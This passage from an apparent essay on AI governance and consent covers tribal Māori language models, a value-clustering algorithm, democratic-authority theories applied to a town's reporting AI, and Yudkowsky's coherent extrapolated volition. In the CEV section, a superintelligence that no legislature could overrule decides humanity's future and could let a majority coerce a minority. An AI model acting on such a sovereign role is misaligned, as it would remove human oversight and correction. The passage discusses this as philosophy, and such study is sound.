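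Keegan hopes to see separate language models for separate tribes, each owned by its tribe, rather than one AI for all Māori. He told 1News that ChatGPT gives a single answer about when the Māori new year falls, whereas Māori are comfortable with several. His idea of tribal models looks much like Nozick's framework, though it rests on a different view of where a group's authority comes from.

Such a group has limited means of enforcing its wishes. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. Large companies trained their chatbots on Māori text and audio without asking, so a community that now withholds its recordings still can't withdraw from the systems already trained on its language. The dispute continues, and Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*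 that the technologist Amber Craig urged in November 2026 that Māori data stay in Māori hands.

### An algorithm that finds several agreements

Te Hiku's contributors knew which community they belonged to, but Ruth's allies may be scattered across the town and not know each other. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find such groups by computer. Earlier methods for combining people's values produced one agreement for everybody, while theirs produces as many as people's differences require.

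1. A software agent describes each person's value system, which has two parts. The *weights* record how much each value matters to her and add up to 1. The *interpretations* score how well each option serves each value. Two friends may both care about safety, for example, and still disagree about whether driving is safer than sharing a car, because one of them is a bad driver.
2. Each agent has a limit on how far it will concede on weights and another on interpretations.
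3. The program links two agents if the gap between them is smaller than both agents' limits, on weights and on interpretations.
4. In each round, every agent moves towards the agents it has links with, while a second force pulls it back towards its original position.
5. The program then checks the gaps again. It breaks links between agents that have drifted too far apart and forms new ones between agents that have come close enough.
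6. The backward pull weakens as the rounds go on, and each connected cluster settles on a single value system. This is the one that gives its members the highest total utility.

An agent's utility is highest, at zero, when the agreement matches its own view exactly. For each score, the loss is (change / (1 − weight))², where the weight is the one the agent gives the value concerned, so people lose more when they concede on things they care about. Suppose two friends both give driving 3 out of 7 for safety, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. If the group settles on 5, the first loses (2/0.4)², or 25, and the second loses (2/0.7)², or about 8.

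The limits on concession make this a theory of exit and not just a way of sorting people. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues intend that nobody should end up in an agreement further from her own values than she will accept. Their updating rule doesn't quite guarantee this, because it compares agents' current positions with each other and never with their starting positions. For example, five people might start at 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 on some scale, care equally about the matter, and each be willing to concede up to 2. Each is within 2 of the next, so the program links them in a chain and they converge on 3. The people at the two ends have then moved by 3, more than they agreed to. Also checking each person's position against her starting point would catch this.

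The researchers tried the method on two datasets. The first came from a 2020 consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality that was choosing an energy policy. The 876 residents in the data had judged six options, such as leaving the matter to the market or generating their own power, and given their reasons. Earlier researchers had inferred from their answers how much each resident cared about five values, including cost, landscape and self-determination. The second dataset treated each of 36 countries in the 2017 European Values Study as one agent. A country's weights were its shares of religious and non-religious people, and its interpretations were those two groups' views on divorce and on same-sex couples as parents.

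Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues gave every agent the same limits on concessions, though nobody had asked the residents or the countries how far they would concede. They took the limits from the spread of distances between pairs of agents and ran the program at several settings.

| Limit on concession | Groups among 876 Dutch residents | Groups among 36 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of distances | 45 | 11 |
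| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | Not needed |

They preferred the eight-group result for the Dutch data because it gave people nearly as much utility as 45 groups and was easier to interpret. The groups had quite different priorities, with one ranking the option of becoming the Netherlands' sustainable energy supplier first and another ranking it last. Among the countries, the median setting separated a mostly Eastern European group, which also contained Italy and Portugal, from a mostly Western European one.

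Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues compared these results with an earlier method that finds one agreement for everyone. In the Dutch case, the version of the earlier method that maximizes total utility left some residents with very low utilities. The version that protects the worst-off kept everyone's utility on interpretations between −12.33 and −8, but most residents did better under the new method. For the countries, using just two agreements instead of one considerably narrowed the range of utilities.

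Some of this improvement is bound to happen, because having more groups lets each agreement sit closer to its members. With 876 groups of one, every resident would have a perfect score. So the comparison is good evidence of how much people lose under a single agreement, but weaker evidence that this is the best way to form groups. To show that, the method would need to beat an ordinary clustering program that also produced eight groups. Another weakness of the European example is that a country can't opt out on behalf of all its citizens. An Italian who isn't religious ends up in the more religious group because of where she lives.

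If no group suits an agent, the agent becomes a group of one and keeps its own values. This happened often at the strictest setting, where the program produced one large group and many tiny ones, a lot of them with a single member. If the question is how an AI should talk, this works well for Ruth, who gets exactly the assistant she wants. It is less useful to a resident of Súdwest-Fryslân when the question is energy policy, because a municipal policy has to cover everyone who lives there.

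### Where sorting stops working

The researchers suggest that the municipality could offer different policies in different areas if most people in each area belong to the same group. But people with similar values don't necessarily live near each other, and a row of wind turbines in one village is visible from the next. The algorithm produces eight rankings but no method for the municipality to choose among them.

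Nozick expected this kind of problem. He noted that real communities, unlike the imaginary worlds in his model, affect one another. If Nadia's former husband joined a group whose AI reports nothing, all its members would have consented to that rule, but Nadia, in another group, would get no warning.

Hirschman similarly argued that people cannot entirely leave a public good. A parent who takes her child out of the public schools still lives among the people those schools educate. Ruth can likewise switch to a more cautious AI, but she stays on the town's power grid.

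Separate groups therefore still need a way to decide together about the grid, threats that cross from one group to another, and what a group owes a member who leaves. Nozick gave some of this work to a central authority that would stop communities from attacking each other, settle their disputes and enforce the right to leave. He left open how people should choose and control that authority.

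## When a vote binds those who lost it, in democratic theory since the 1990s

No matter how the residents sort themselves into groups, they still share a power grid and need some rule about threats, so at some point they will vote and some of them will lose. Several democratic theorists since the 1990s have argued that the losers should usually accept the result, even if they never agreed to the procedure and still think the result is wrong.

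### Equal votes when people disagree about rights

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron begins from what he calls the "circumstances of politics", in which people feel the need for a common decision but disagree about what it should be (Latham-Gambi, *The Circumstances of Politics*). In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), Waldron observes that a society can manage without an agreed answer on the meaning of *Hamlet*, but not on many questions about rights, because people have to act on the answer.

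An exception to majority rule for decisions that violate someone's rights would reopen the dispute that the vote was meant to settle, because people disagree about which decisions violate rights. Ruth thinks that reporting violates her privacy, while Nadia thinks that silence violates her right to safety. If either could set the rule aside whenever she believed her rights were at stake, the town would have no common rule.

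Waldron imagines an outvoted citizen who asks why these particular people got to decide, and why they didn't give more weight to those who agreed with her. If a legislature made the decision, there are decent answers to both questions. She had the same vote as everyone else in choosing its members, and majority voting gives her the most say she can have while everyone else has an equal say.

A theorem Kenneth May proved in 1952 supports this. For a choice between two options, only majority rule treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. A two-thirds rule doesn't treat the options alike, because 34 votes in the town to keep the present arrangement would beat 66 to change it. A vote for the status quo would count for nearly twice as much as a vote for change. Nobody can opt out of the grid without leaving it, so Ruth could stay and refuse only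 if she had a veto, which would rank her judgment above that of her 99 neighbours combined. This is a very good argument against broad opt-outs from shared decisions.

Waldron does limit what people may vote on. Passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat shouldn't vote on who goes overboard, though they may vote on whether to draw straws. The town could likewise vote on a general rule about reports, but not on whether to report Ruth.

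Waldron also denies that losing a vote is tyranny in itself. He distinguishes the people who voted on the losing side from the people whose rights the decision concerns, and worries mainly when they are the same people. Suppose 30 residents confide in the AI every day and 70 hardly use it. If all 30 vote against reporting and all 70 vote for it, the majority is giving away other people's privacy. If both groups are split, the vote probably reflects honest disagreement. Waldron expects such splits where people take rights seriously, and his argument applies only to societies where they do and where elections, the legislature and the courts work reasonably well.

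Ruth can still campaign for repeal. She can also go to court over a false report, since Waldron assumes that courts check whether officials follow the law. He respects the British arrangement, in which judges may declare that a law raises a problem about rights, but he doesn't want them to have the final word on the rule itself.

Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replied that courts and legislatures should both be able to veto laws that might reasonably seem to violate fundamental rights. A second veto makes sense if wrongly passing such a law is worse than wrongly blocking it. That seems true of a rule that the AI report everything people say at home, but it is much less clear for a rule about serious threats. Waldron points out that a court can also violate rights by striking down a law that protects them, and here the person left unprotected would be Nadia.

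### Equality that people can see

Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, asked how Waldron gets from equal respect to majority rule in a legislature. The philosopher Thomas Christiano offers an argument for that step that also limits what the majority may do. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) explains that a society must treat people as equals in ways they can see, which he calls public equality. A citizen outvoted on a law she thinks unjust can still see her equality in her equal vote, though not in the law itself. When people disagree about how to live, they can also see their equality in rights to conscience, expression, association and privacy, and in a minimum income or its equivalent.

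Because public equality is the reason for both the vote and the rights, a majority that knowingly violates the core of those rights loses its authority on that matter. Ruth then has no duty to obey. Christiano's critic Corey Brettschneider thought that a democratic decision should keep some weight even when rights outweigh it. Christiano answered with the example of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. Missing a few votes is a small loss, so if democratic decisions always carried some weight, this one might outweigh that loss, and it clearly shouldn't.

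The example works because the violation is obvious. Christiano accepts that a majority can commit even major injustices without losing its authority, as long as those injustices don't amount to publicly treating people as unequal. He thinks courts may strike down clear violations if they can do so reliably and leave other laws alone, but he isn't sure American courts meet this condition.

Christiano also sees a problem when the same people keep losing. Suppose 60 residents vote as a bloc on 20 questions about the AI, and the other 40 lose every time. If everyone voted by tossing a coin, the chance of a given resident losing all 20 votes would be less than one in a million. The 40 have equal votes but no influence, which he considers a violation of public equality. He suggests giving such a group partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation. His argument for democracy therefore supports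 a kind of opt-out for a group that can never win, but not for a resident who has lost only once.

### When refusing has no effect

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that fairness alone can't explain why votes bind people, since a coin toss is also fair and much cheaper than an election. Waldron could reply that a coin toss treats everyone's opinion equally only because it ignores them all. But Estlund thinks we want opinions to count partly because we expect them to lead to better decisions than chance would.

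Even if good decisions matter, expertise alone doesn't give anyone the right to rule. Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Reasonable people can doubt that someone is an expert, and they needn't accept commands that depend on a claim they reasonably doubt. A company may know far more about power grids than Ruth's neighbours do without having any right to govern them.

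Most people agree that consent has no effect in some conditions, such as under threat. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, argues that a refusal to consent can also have no effect, if it is wrong to refuse. In his example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and Joe refuses. If authority always required consent, Joe would have escaped hers by behaving despicably. Estlund concludes that Joe is under her authority anyway, and calls this normative consent. If she sends him for bandages when it would be wiser to look for water, he should still fetch the bandages, though he needn't obey if her mistake is grave enough.

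Normative consent differs from the predicted consent Enoch discussed because it depends on what Joe *ought* to agree to, regardless of what he would say or whether anyone asked him.

Estlund extends the idea to government by imagining a place without courts, where people start forming juries. He regards the lack of any common system of judgment as a humanitarian disaster, like severe poverty, and thinks everyone has a duty to do their fair share to end it. That duty includes accepting the juries' verdicts, even some mistaken ones. A motorcycle gang that set up its own courts couldn't demand the same. The duty to accept verdicts arises only if the procedure tends to get things right and people with any reasonable point of view can accept that it does. Estlund argues that a suitable democracy meets both conditions.

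The theory would be dangerous if anyone could cancel Ruth's refusal by saying she ought to agree. Estlund says some wrongful refusals remain binding. If you have often borrowed a friend's car, you may be wrong to refuse to lend her yours, but she still may not take it. He has no complete test for which wrongful refusals remain binding, but he notes that when a refusal of authority has no effect, the only result is a duty to obey, not permission to interfere with a person's body or property. Ruth might therefore have a duty not to tamper with the town's AI, but it wouldn't follow that the AI may listen in her living room.

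In a dissertation on Estlund's theory, Hall objects that normative consent would bind people to whichever procedure makes the best decisions, not to democracy. Estlund can answer that reasonable people disagree about which procedure that is, but this answer gets weaker as their doubts about a procedure become harder to defend. If an AI had run power grids for ten years with far fewer failures than human operators, refusing its instructions during a blackout might be as wrong as refusing the flight attendant's. We could learn little from that record about whether the AI should report bonfires, because Ruth and her neighbours disagree about the value of privacy as well as about facts.

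### The power to contest

Philip Pettit is less concerned with whether Ruth must obey than with whether she is at someone's mercy. In *Program for a Progressive Politics*, Pettit (2009) holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. He rejects the common view that people are free when others give them free rein, because a rider who lets a horse's reins go slack can still pull on them. If the AI's owner could read Ruth's conversations whenever it liked, she would lack this freedom even if it never read them. Pettit also holds that a hindrance people control themselves does not reduce their freedom, so Ruth loses none if she asks the AI to block gambling sites and can unblock them later.

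A majority can also dominate. In *Republican Freedom and Contestatory Democratization* (1999), Pettit therefore argued that democracy needs both elections and standing ways to contest decisions. He has compared voters to authors and people who contest decisions to editors. For this to work, the town would have to publish its reasons and give Ruth an impartial hearing. She wouldn't get a veto and might lose again, but she would be entitled to an answer beyond the vote count.

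*Democracy and Judicial Review* similarly defends courts because they let individuals vindicate their rights against the government much as they do against each other. This defense doesn't depend on judges deciding better than legislators. Waldron thinks people often go to court to give their opinions more weight than they would have in an election. The town could partly meet his objection by letting the impartial body send a rule back for another vote instead of striking it down.

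### What Ruth could still refuse

In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff uses "authority gaps" for laws that don't morally bind the people they are meant to bind. The four philosophers' arguments seem to leave such gaps in different cases, though none of them was writing about a town with an AI.

| | One tone of voice for everyone | Reports to neighbours or police | No operator watching the grid |
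|---|---|---|---|
| Waldron | The town doesn't need a common answer, but if it votes for one, Ruth's remedy is repeal | The rule binds her, and she can go to court over a false report | Binds her until a later vote changes it |
| Christiano | Binds her unless it intrudes on something like conscience | A rule about serious threats binds her, but general surveillance at home doesn't | Binds her unless she belongs to a group that always loses |
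| Estlund | She does nothing wrong by refusing, so she has no duty to go along | She may have a duty not to obstruct warnings, but the listening needs its own justification | Binds her through modest mistakes but not grave ones |
| Pettit | She can ask for her own setting and a reasoned answer if the town says no | She can contest both a report and the rule | She can demand a review, and the town must be able to take back control |

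Waldron and Christiano disagree most about general surveillance. If Ruth's neighbours vote for it in good faith, after a proper debate, Waldron would tell her to accept the rule and work to repeal it. Christiano would say she has no duty to obey, and that a court might be right to strike the rule down.

Conscientious objection mostly helps people who are told to carry out a decision. If the town tells an engineer to disconnect the operator's console and she refuses because she thinks it's wrong, the town can usually send someone else. She keeps her conscience clear and the plan goes ahead. If she refused to repair a line during a storm, her case would be more like Joe's. Ruth, who only uses the electricity, has no task to refuse. She could break the law openly, for example by withholding her payments, and accept the penalty. Christiano thinks that accepting punishment can show good faith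 and a general respect for law, but denies that it proves the particular law was binding.

Repeal is useful only if the town can still undo what it did. It can reverse a change to the AI's tone in an afternoon, but if it dismisses its operators and dismantles the control room, next year's majority may be unable to restore the old system, even if everyone has changed their mind. Equal respect for voters is a reason to let today's majority decide, but hardly a reason to let it take the choice away from a later one. Ruth therefore has a strong claim to have the operators kept on during a trial period, even if she has no claim to stop the trial.

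### Who votes when a model serves the world?

The town can at least identify its residents, but a company's model may answer people in nearly every country, and its answers affect others who never use it. Under the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should have a right to take part in making it. Bachmann and colleagues similarly count the general public among those with a stake in an AI system.

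*Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) argues that the all-affected principle gives too many people a vote. In an example it takes from Nozick, four men propose to one woman. Her answer affects all four deeply, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Giving her extra votes wouldn't help, because the suitors shouldn't have any. The same goes for some groups. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, and if they could vote on admissions, they would outnumber its students and faculty. The principle therefore needs a separate account of what people and groups may decide alone. Some defenders reply that everyone affected should draw those boundaries together. The chapter answers that a global majority would lose its authority if it abolished, say, the Navajo Nation's self-government.

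In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin described another problem with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. Who is affected depends on what people decide, so nobody can list the voters before the vote. He concluded that the principle points towards giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

Even a complete list of voters wouldn't guarantee a fair result. The 2024 chapter describes a hypothetical case in which factories in Peru, a country of 30 million people, pollute the air of 10 million Bolivians. If nearly all Peruvians vote to protect the factories, they win by about three to one unless each Bolivian vote counts for more than three Peruvian ones. A worldwide vote on how a model discusses a small religion would have the same problem, because the religion's followers care a great deal and almost everyone else cares only slightly.

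Bachmann and colleagues accept that different groups may deserve different weights, and suggest that something like a deliberative council, advised by experts, should set them. But somebody then has to choose the council. Christiano raised this kind of regress against Waldron, who replied that people have to design some procedure even though they will disagree about that too. His reply is reasonable for a country, where a legislature already exists and can reform itself, but the users of a chatbot have no such body to start from.

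The chapter argues that an international commission would be better than a joint vote in the pollution case, because Bolivians could contest its decisions without having to outvote Peru. This is close to what Pettit wants. The chapter also argues that a vote shared with seven billion others is unlikely to give anyone control over her life. If friends at a restaurant vote on what you will eat, you are less autonomous than if you order for yourself. The chapter therefore favours separate institutions for groups with shared commitments, as long as they treat outsiders justly. It leaves open whether public equality might require a global vote.

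Christiano hopes for a global political community in the long run. But his argument for equal votes works best where people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops, which he thinks is true within many states and much less so between them. For now he recommends fair negotiation between governments that represent their citizens. This approach would suit AI reasonably well, since countries could set different rules for reporting and negotiate over dangers that cross borders.

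### When a company holds the vote

Suppose the company that supplies the town's AI invites 1,000 people to vote on its principles, including when it should report a user. Ruth could ask, as Waldron's imagined citizen does, why those 1,000 people should decide. If the company drew them by lot from everyone the AI affects, it can reasonably answer that she had the same chance of being chosen as anyone else. If it invited its own customers, it has no answer for Nadia, who may not be a customer.

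Equal votes also mean little if the company can ignore the result. The 2024 chapter points out that subjects would have no power even under a kind monarch who considered their interests and let advocates plead for them. Legislators who ignore the public can lose their seats, but executives who ignore a panel answer mainly to the company's owners, unless a law or contract requires otherwise. Ruth can hope for repeal only if the company promises another vote and can reverse the effects of the first. Retraining the model would not recall a report that has already reached the police.

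A consultation without these features may still improve the company's rules, and it is probably better than asking nobody. But it only advises the company, and Ruth would have no duty under any of these arguments to accept what the company does with that advice. To come closer to creating such a duty, the company would have to publish the voting rule beforehand, commit itself to the result, schedule a second vote, and let an independent body hear complaints between the two votes.

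A law is probably the simpler route for reporting and the grid. If an elected legislature decides when an AI may report its users, Waldron's argument applies directly, and Ruth can write to her representative, challenge false reports in court and vote in the next election. But a legislature can do this only for its own country. Elsewhere, the model would follow local law or, where there was none, the company's rules.

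## Yudkowsky's 2004 case for starting from a collective volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the first instruction for a single AI more capable than all of humanity. He was a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that hoped to build such an AI. Countries can pass different laws about chatbots, but no legislature could overrule this AI, and its first instructions might settle the future for everyone. Yudkowsky didn't think programmers had any right to choose humanity's values. He wanted the AI to work out what humanity would decide if people were wiser, and to start from everyone's will together instead of each person's separately.

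When Yudkowsky (2004) announced the essay in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, he joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the whole species was fine with the plan. That silence would have failed Simmons's first condition for tacit consent, because almost nobody knew there was anything to object to. The proposal itself relies on a prediction of what people would want.

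### What the AI would predict

The AI would model each person's mind to predict her extrapolated volition, including how her wishes would change if she were more like the person she wants to be. Fred asked for the wrong box only because he lacked one fact. In a harder case of Yudkowsky's, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred says Steve hurts people, but the AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. His extrapolated volition therefore doesn't include the murder.

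Some predictions of what a person would want deserve more trust than others. Yudkowsky used "spread" for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, "muddle" for how far they contradict each other, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. Fred would accept box B once he saw the diamond, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he would be unable to understand his own extrapolated wish.

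The AI would also predict how people would influence one another as they grew wiser together. It would then look for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions without strong opposition, and act only where it found some. The current account of the proposal is Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference site entry that Yudkowsky was still amending in 2023. In its example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, but not on the best pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

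This resembles a protected sphere but is less secure. The AI leaves Ruth's pizza alone because humanity has no coherent view about it. If most people's extrapolated volitions strongly opposed her choice of companion or religion, humanity could have a coherent view about that too. Extrapolation might remove many nosy preferences, as it removed Fred's wish to kill Steve, but the definition does not exclude those that remain.

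### The blocking rule and its withdrawal

Yudkowsky's notion of coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might therefore override a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He gave no formula, but an invented one illustrates the idea. Suppose 60 of the town's 100 residents want a chummy AI for everyone with a strength of 1 each, and we halve their total to 30 because their wishes are muddled. Ten residents who clearly oppose it with a strength of 5 each have a total of 50, so they prevail. Ruth alone, with a strength of 5, would lose. Among eight billion people her objection would count for almost nothing, so the rule protects sizeable groups with strong feelings but does little for a lone dissenter.

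Yudkowsky added that it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it, and that the AI should be slow to accept a "yes" and listen carefully for a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. He thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

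A preference for "no" could make it easier for Ruth and her allies to stop the AI from pushing everyone towards one way of life, but it could also make it easier for other people to restrict her. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and less still when preventing it would rule out only a narrow range of futures. A ban on garden bonfires rules out a very narrow range, so it would need relatively little agreement.

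Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky changed his mind, and he left both versions in the essay. He now worried that if strong minorities could block any change, humanity might never agree to replace the programmers' first design, however poor it was. A requirement to compromise is itself a rule about making rules, and it would be almost impossible to abolish if abolishing it also required compromise. He wanted to live in a world that required compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for making them. He therefore treated the blocking rule as something humanity might choose later, and would allow it in the AI's first procedure only if it didn't demand "unrealistic unanimity" or otherwise get in the way of improvements.

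Locke and Rousseau wanted everyone's agreement to found a society and let majorities decide afterwards. Yudkowsky reverses this order. He would let a strong enough win settle the founding, and would like compromise afterwards. Ruth and her allies would lose their power to block the one decision that determines whether they ever get that power back. Elsewhere in the essay, he describes that decision as a majority vote of extrapolated volitions.

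The Arbital entry returns to the idea that strong preferences should count for more. If a small minority strongly opposes cruelty to animals, and few others gain much from it, the minority should be able to prevent it. The entry mentions a parliamentary model of bargaining as one way to do this, although Yudkowsky accepted in 2023 that its original negotiation baseline gives far too much power to people who want to hurt others.

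### Why not carry out each person's own wish?

Yudkowsky considered whether the AI should give every individual their own wish, to avoid "a tyranny of the extrapolated majority". He thought individual volition could make sense as a final dynamic but not as an initial one. The initial dynamic is the first procedure the AI runs, and it is used to find out what should replace it. A final dynamic is one that people go on living under.

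In a mailing list message that June, Yudkowsky (2004, *Collective Volition*) explained how the replacement would work. The AI would treat its own decisions as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would decide, rather than act as a separate servant trying to satisfy humanity's wishes. Those decisions could include rewriting the AI or replacing it with something that isn't an AI.

The argument for a collective start goes roughly as follows:

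1. The programmers will probably make mistakes in the first design.
2. If the AI starts from humanity's volition as a whole, that volition can choose any successor, including one that gives each person control of her own life. It can therefore correct the mistakes.
3. If the AI starts by carrying out each person's volition separately, the programmers must first write rules about who counts as an individual and what happens when individuals affect one another.
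4. Those rules apply to everybody, so no individual's volition can change them, and any mistakes in them are permanent.

Yudkowsky favored a collective start because of what he called a "one-way hatch": people could go from a collective dynamic to an individual one but not back. He wrote that if only the reverse move were possible, he would advocate starting with an individual dynamic. So his case doesn't depend on believing that groups matter more than their members.

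Deciding who counts is hard, and if the programmers started from individual volitions, they would have to get the answer right the first time. Yudkowsky would instead extrapolate the collective volition of the people alive today and let the majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky used infants to illustrate the risk of extrapolating each person's volition separately. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, though its parents want that for it and its genes normally produce it. An AI that extrapolated only the infant's volition might turn it into some powerful but alien mind, to its parents' grief. He expected 95% of humanity to want to prevent this, but such an AI would ignore them unless the infant's extrapolated volition gave their wishes weight. He had a similar worry about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. He allowed that a later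 civilisation might take the infants' side, but he didn't want to settle the matter in the first design.

This is a strong argument against treating every mind alike, but a weaker one for putting adults under a collective will, since most theories that start from individuals make an exception for children. Locke, for instance, didn't expect children to consent until they came of age. Programmers could start from adults' separate wills and appoint guardians for everyone else. Yudkowsky could reply that they would then be fixing the age of adulthood, and the test for needing a guardian, forever. That seems right, but it only gives the programmers a reason to leave that boundary open to revision. They could still guarantee a private life to people like Ruth, who are adults by any plausible test.

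### "Not over me, but over themselves"

One reader, Christian Rovner, worried that extrapolated majorities might do terrible things to minorities and that nothing in the design prevented it. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could learn about inalienable rights only from people who believed in them, and that the majority might win if most of extrapolated humanity didn't share the belief. He asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him if he didn't share it. Rovner replied that he would want it to have power "not over me, but over themselves."

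Yudkowsky said that this was again an individual dynamic, with its structure fixed in advance. Rovner protested that libertarians don't impose their will on anyone. Yudkowsky urged him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Yudkowsky admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design something that allowed coercion. He had once been a strict libertarian, but had come to think that a world where nobody affected anybody without consent would lose much of human nature, including good parts.

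Rovner was asking for a protected sphere, which is a much smaller demand than power over other people. Yudkowsky is right that this still restricts other people, since they can no longer decide what happens inside it. But stopping Dan from switching on Ruth's companion mode restricts him far less than letting him do it would restrict her, because he would still control his own companion mode and she would lose control of hers.

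It is hard to decide what belongs inside the private sphere. Yudkowsky imagines a cruel majority passing a rule that anyone with computing power may do what they like with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. This is an extreme libertarian rule about private spheres. Starting from individuals would permit the same thing unless the programmers had remembered to count the created beings as individuals.

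His wider objection to writing rights into the AI was that other people would write in different ones. He imagined that al-Qaeda's programmers were about to build a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake. He would advise them not to trust their present beliefs and to consult all of humanity, so he thought he should follow the same advice. They would have as much reason to object to his building in his own bill of rights as he would to their building in theirs. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he repeated that programmers shouldn't give an AI a set of ideas they happen to favour, such as libertarianism or socialism.

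The thought experiment is less damaging to protected spheres than he supposed. In his story, the terrorists know that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, but they accept a worldwide extrapolation because they expect that everyone who thinks for long enough will accept Islam. If they doubted this, they might well ask an atheist programmer to make his AI leave Muslims alone, and he could ask the same of them. Rules of mutual non-interference can appeal to people who expect to lose a vote. Such a bargain would still leave out the women and children inside each community, as Okin warned about groups in general, so someone would have to decide what a community may do to its own members.

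### Is the hatch really one-way?

People who start as individuals can form collective arrangements by contract, as Nozick's communities do. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example of how much they might gain. A million people each own a distant galaxy. Each values using it for herself a thousand times as much as using it for something they all care about, such as a flourishing civilisation. Acting alone, each would keep her galaxy. If they all devoted their galaxies to the shared goal, each would get a million galaxies' worth of something she values a thousandth as much, so she would be a thousand times better off by her own standards.

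Forethought at first hoped that voluntary contracts could achieve this, but became sceptical. Each person does best if everyone else contributes and she doesn't. In a group of a million, a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes that temptation, but a single refusal, even an irrational one, defeats it. If 90% of the signatures are enough, each person has reason to sign only if there is a fair chance that hers will be decisive. In Forethought's model, such contracts usually fail in groups of thousands to tens of millions unless the gains are enormous.

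Advanced technology could make matters worse by letting people alter their own minds. Someone who expected such a contract might make herself stop caring about the shared goal. The contract's designer would then leave her out because she would no longer agree to pay, and others might still fund the goal. If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would be left to sign. Forethought's researchers looked less closely at contracts with several rounds, but think some version might work. For now they favour spreading power widely under governments that can tax people, which is a collective arrangement with compulsory membership.

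This gives Yudkowsky some support, because it shows that moving from an individual start to a collective arrangement is difficult, though not impossible. A contract also binds only the people who sign it. If the AI's first rules failed to protect some kind of mind, the signatories could agree to treat such minds well, but they couldn't make anyone else do so.

The programmers could get round that by adding an amendment rule to the individual start. The AI might protect each person's sphere unless, say, 95% of extrapolated volitions agreed to redraw it. People could then move in either direction. Yudkowsky would probably object that such a high threshold brings back the inertia he feared, and Ruth would point out that 95% could still vote her protection away. Both objections are right, but the argument is now about how large a majority to require. Buchanan and Tullock would recognise this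 as a choice between the harm of unwanted decisions and the time and effort of reaching agreement.

A collective start can lead to an individual dynamic only if the extrapolated majority wants one, and the people who most need an individual dynamic are those whose majority opposes it. Yudkowsky conceded that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent bloc and 20% another, it was "a real possibility" that the 80% would vote to disenfranchise the 20%, or make sure that they grew up selfish too. A disenfranchised 20% would have no vote to reopen the question.

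| First procedure | If the extrapolated majority would respect individuals | If it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Collective | It can fix the programmers' mistakes and give each person control of her own life | It can coerce a minority and take away its vote |
| Individual, with no amendment rule | The programmers' mistakes remain, and people struggle to act together | Everyone the programmers' rules count as an individual keeps her protection |

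Yudkowsky's argument compares how many options each starting point keeps open, but not how bad the worst outcomes are. Being stuck with an individual dynamic might mean the majority misses a happier world, while a collective dynamic that goes wrong could subject a minority to lasting mistreatment by an AI that nobody can escape. Someone who gives much more weight to that mistreatment could accept everything Yudkowsky says about reversibility and still prefer to start from individuals.

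Yudkowsky did not simply ban the worst outcomes because every exception adds complexity and another chance of error, and it might rule out something more sensible than the programmers understood. He also thought it would be shameful to override humanity's decision if that decision would have turned out kind.

### Whether there is a verdict to find

Starting from a collective volition works only if people's extrapolated wishes agree to some extent. Yudkowsky expected many disagreements to disappear if people knew more and thought more. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, as with Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other, while good will adds up, as with Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who both loved everyone.

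The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that a single collective volition would emerge, because any prediction covers many possible futures. *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, a mailing-list message from August 2005, raises a related problem. Minds that keep learning might tend to settle into one of a few outlooks, and the outlook a person reaches might depend on her surroundings. Ruth's extrapolated vote would then depend partly on the surroundings the AI imagined for her. The AI could choose whichever outlook most people would reach on average, but the message expresses discomfort with using this to set the starting point.

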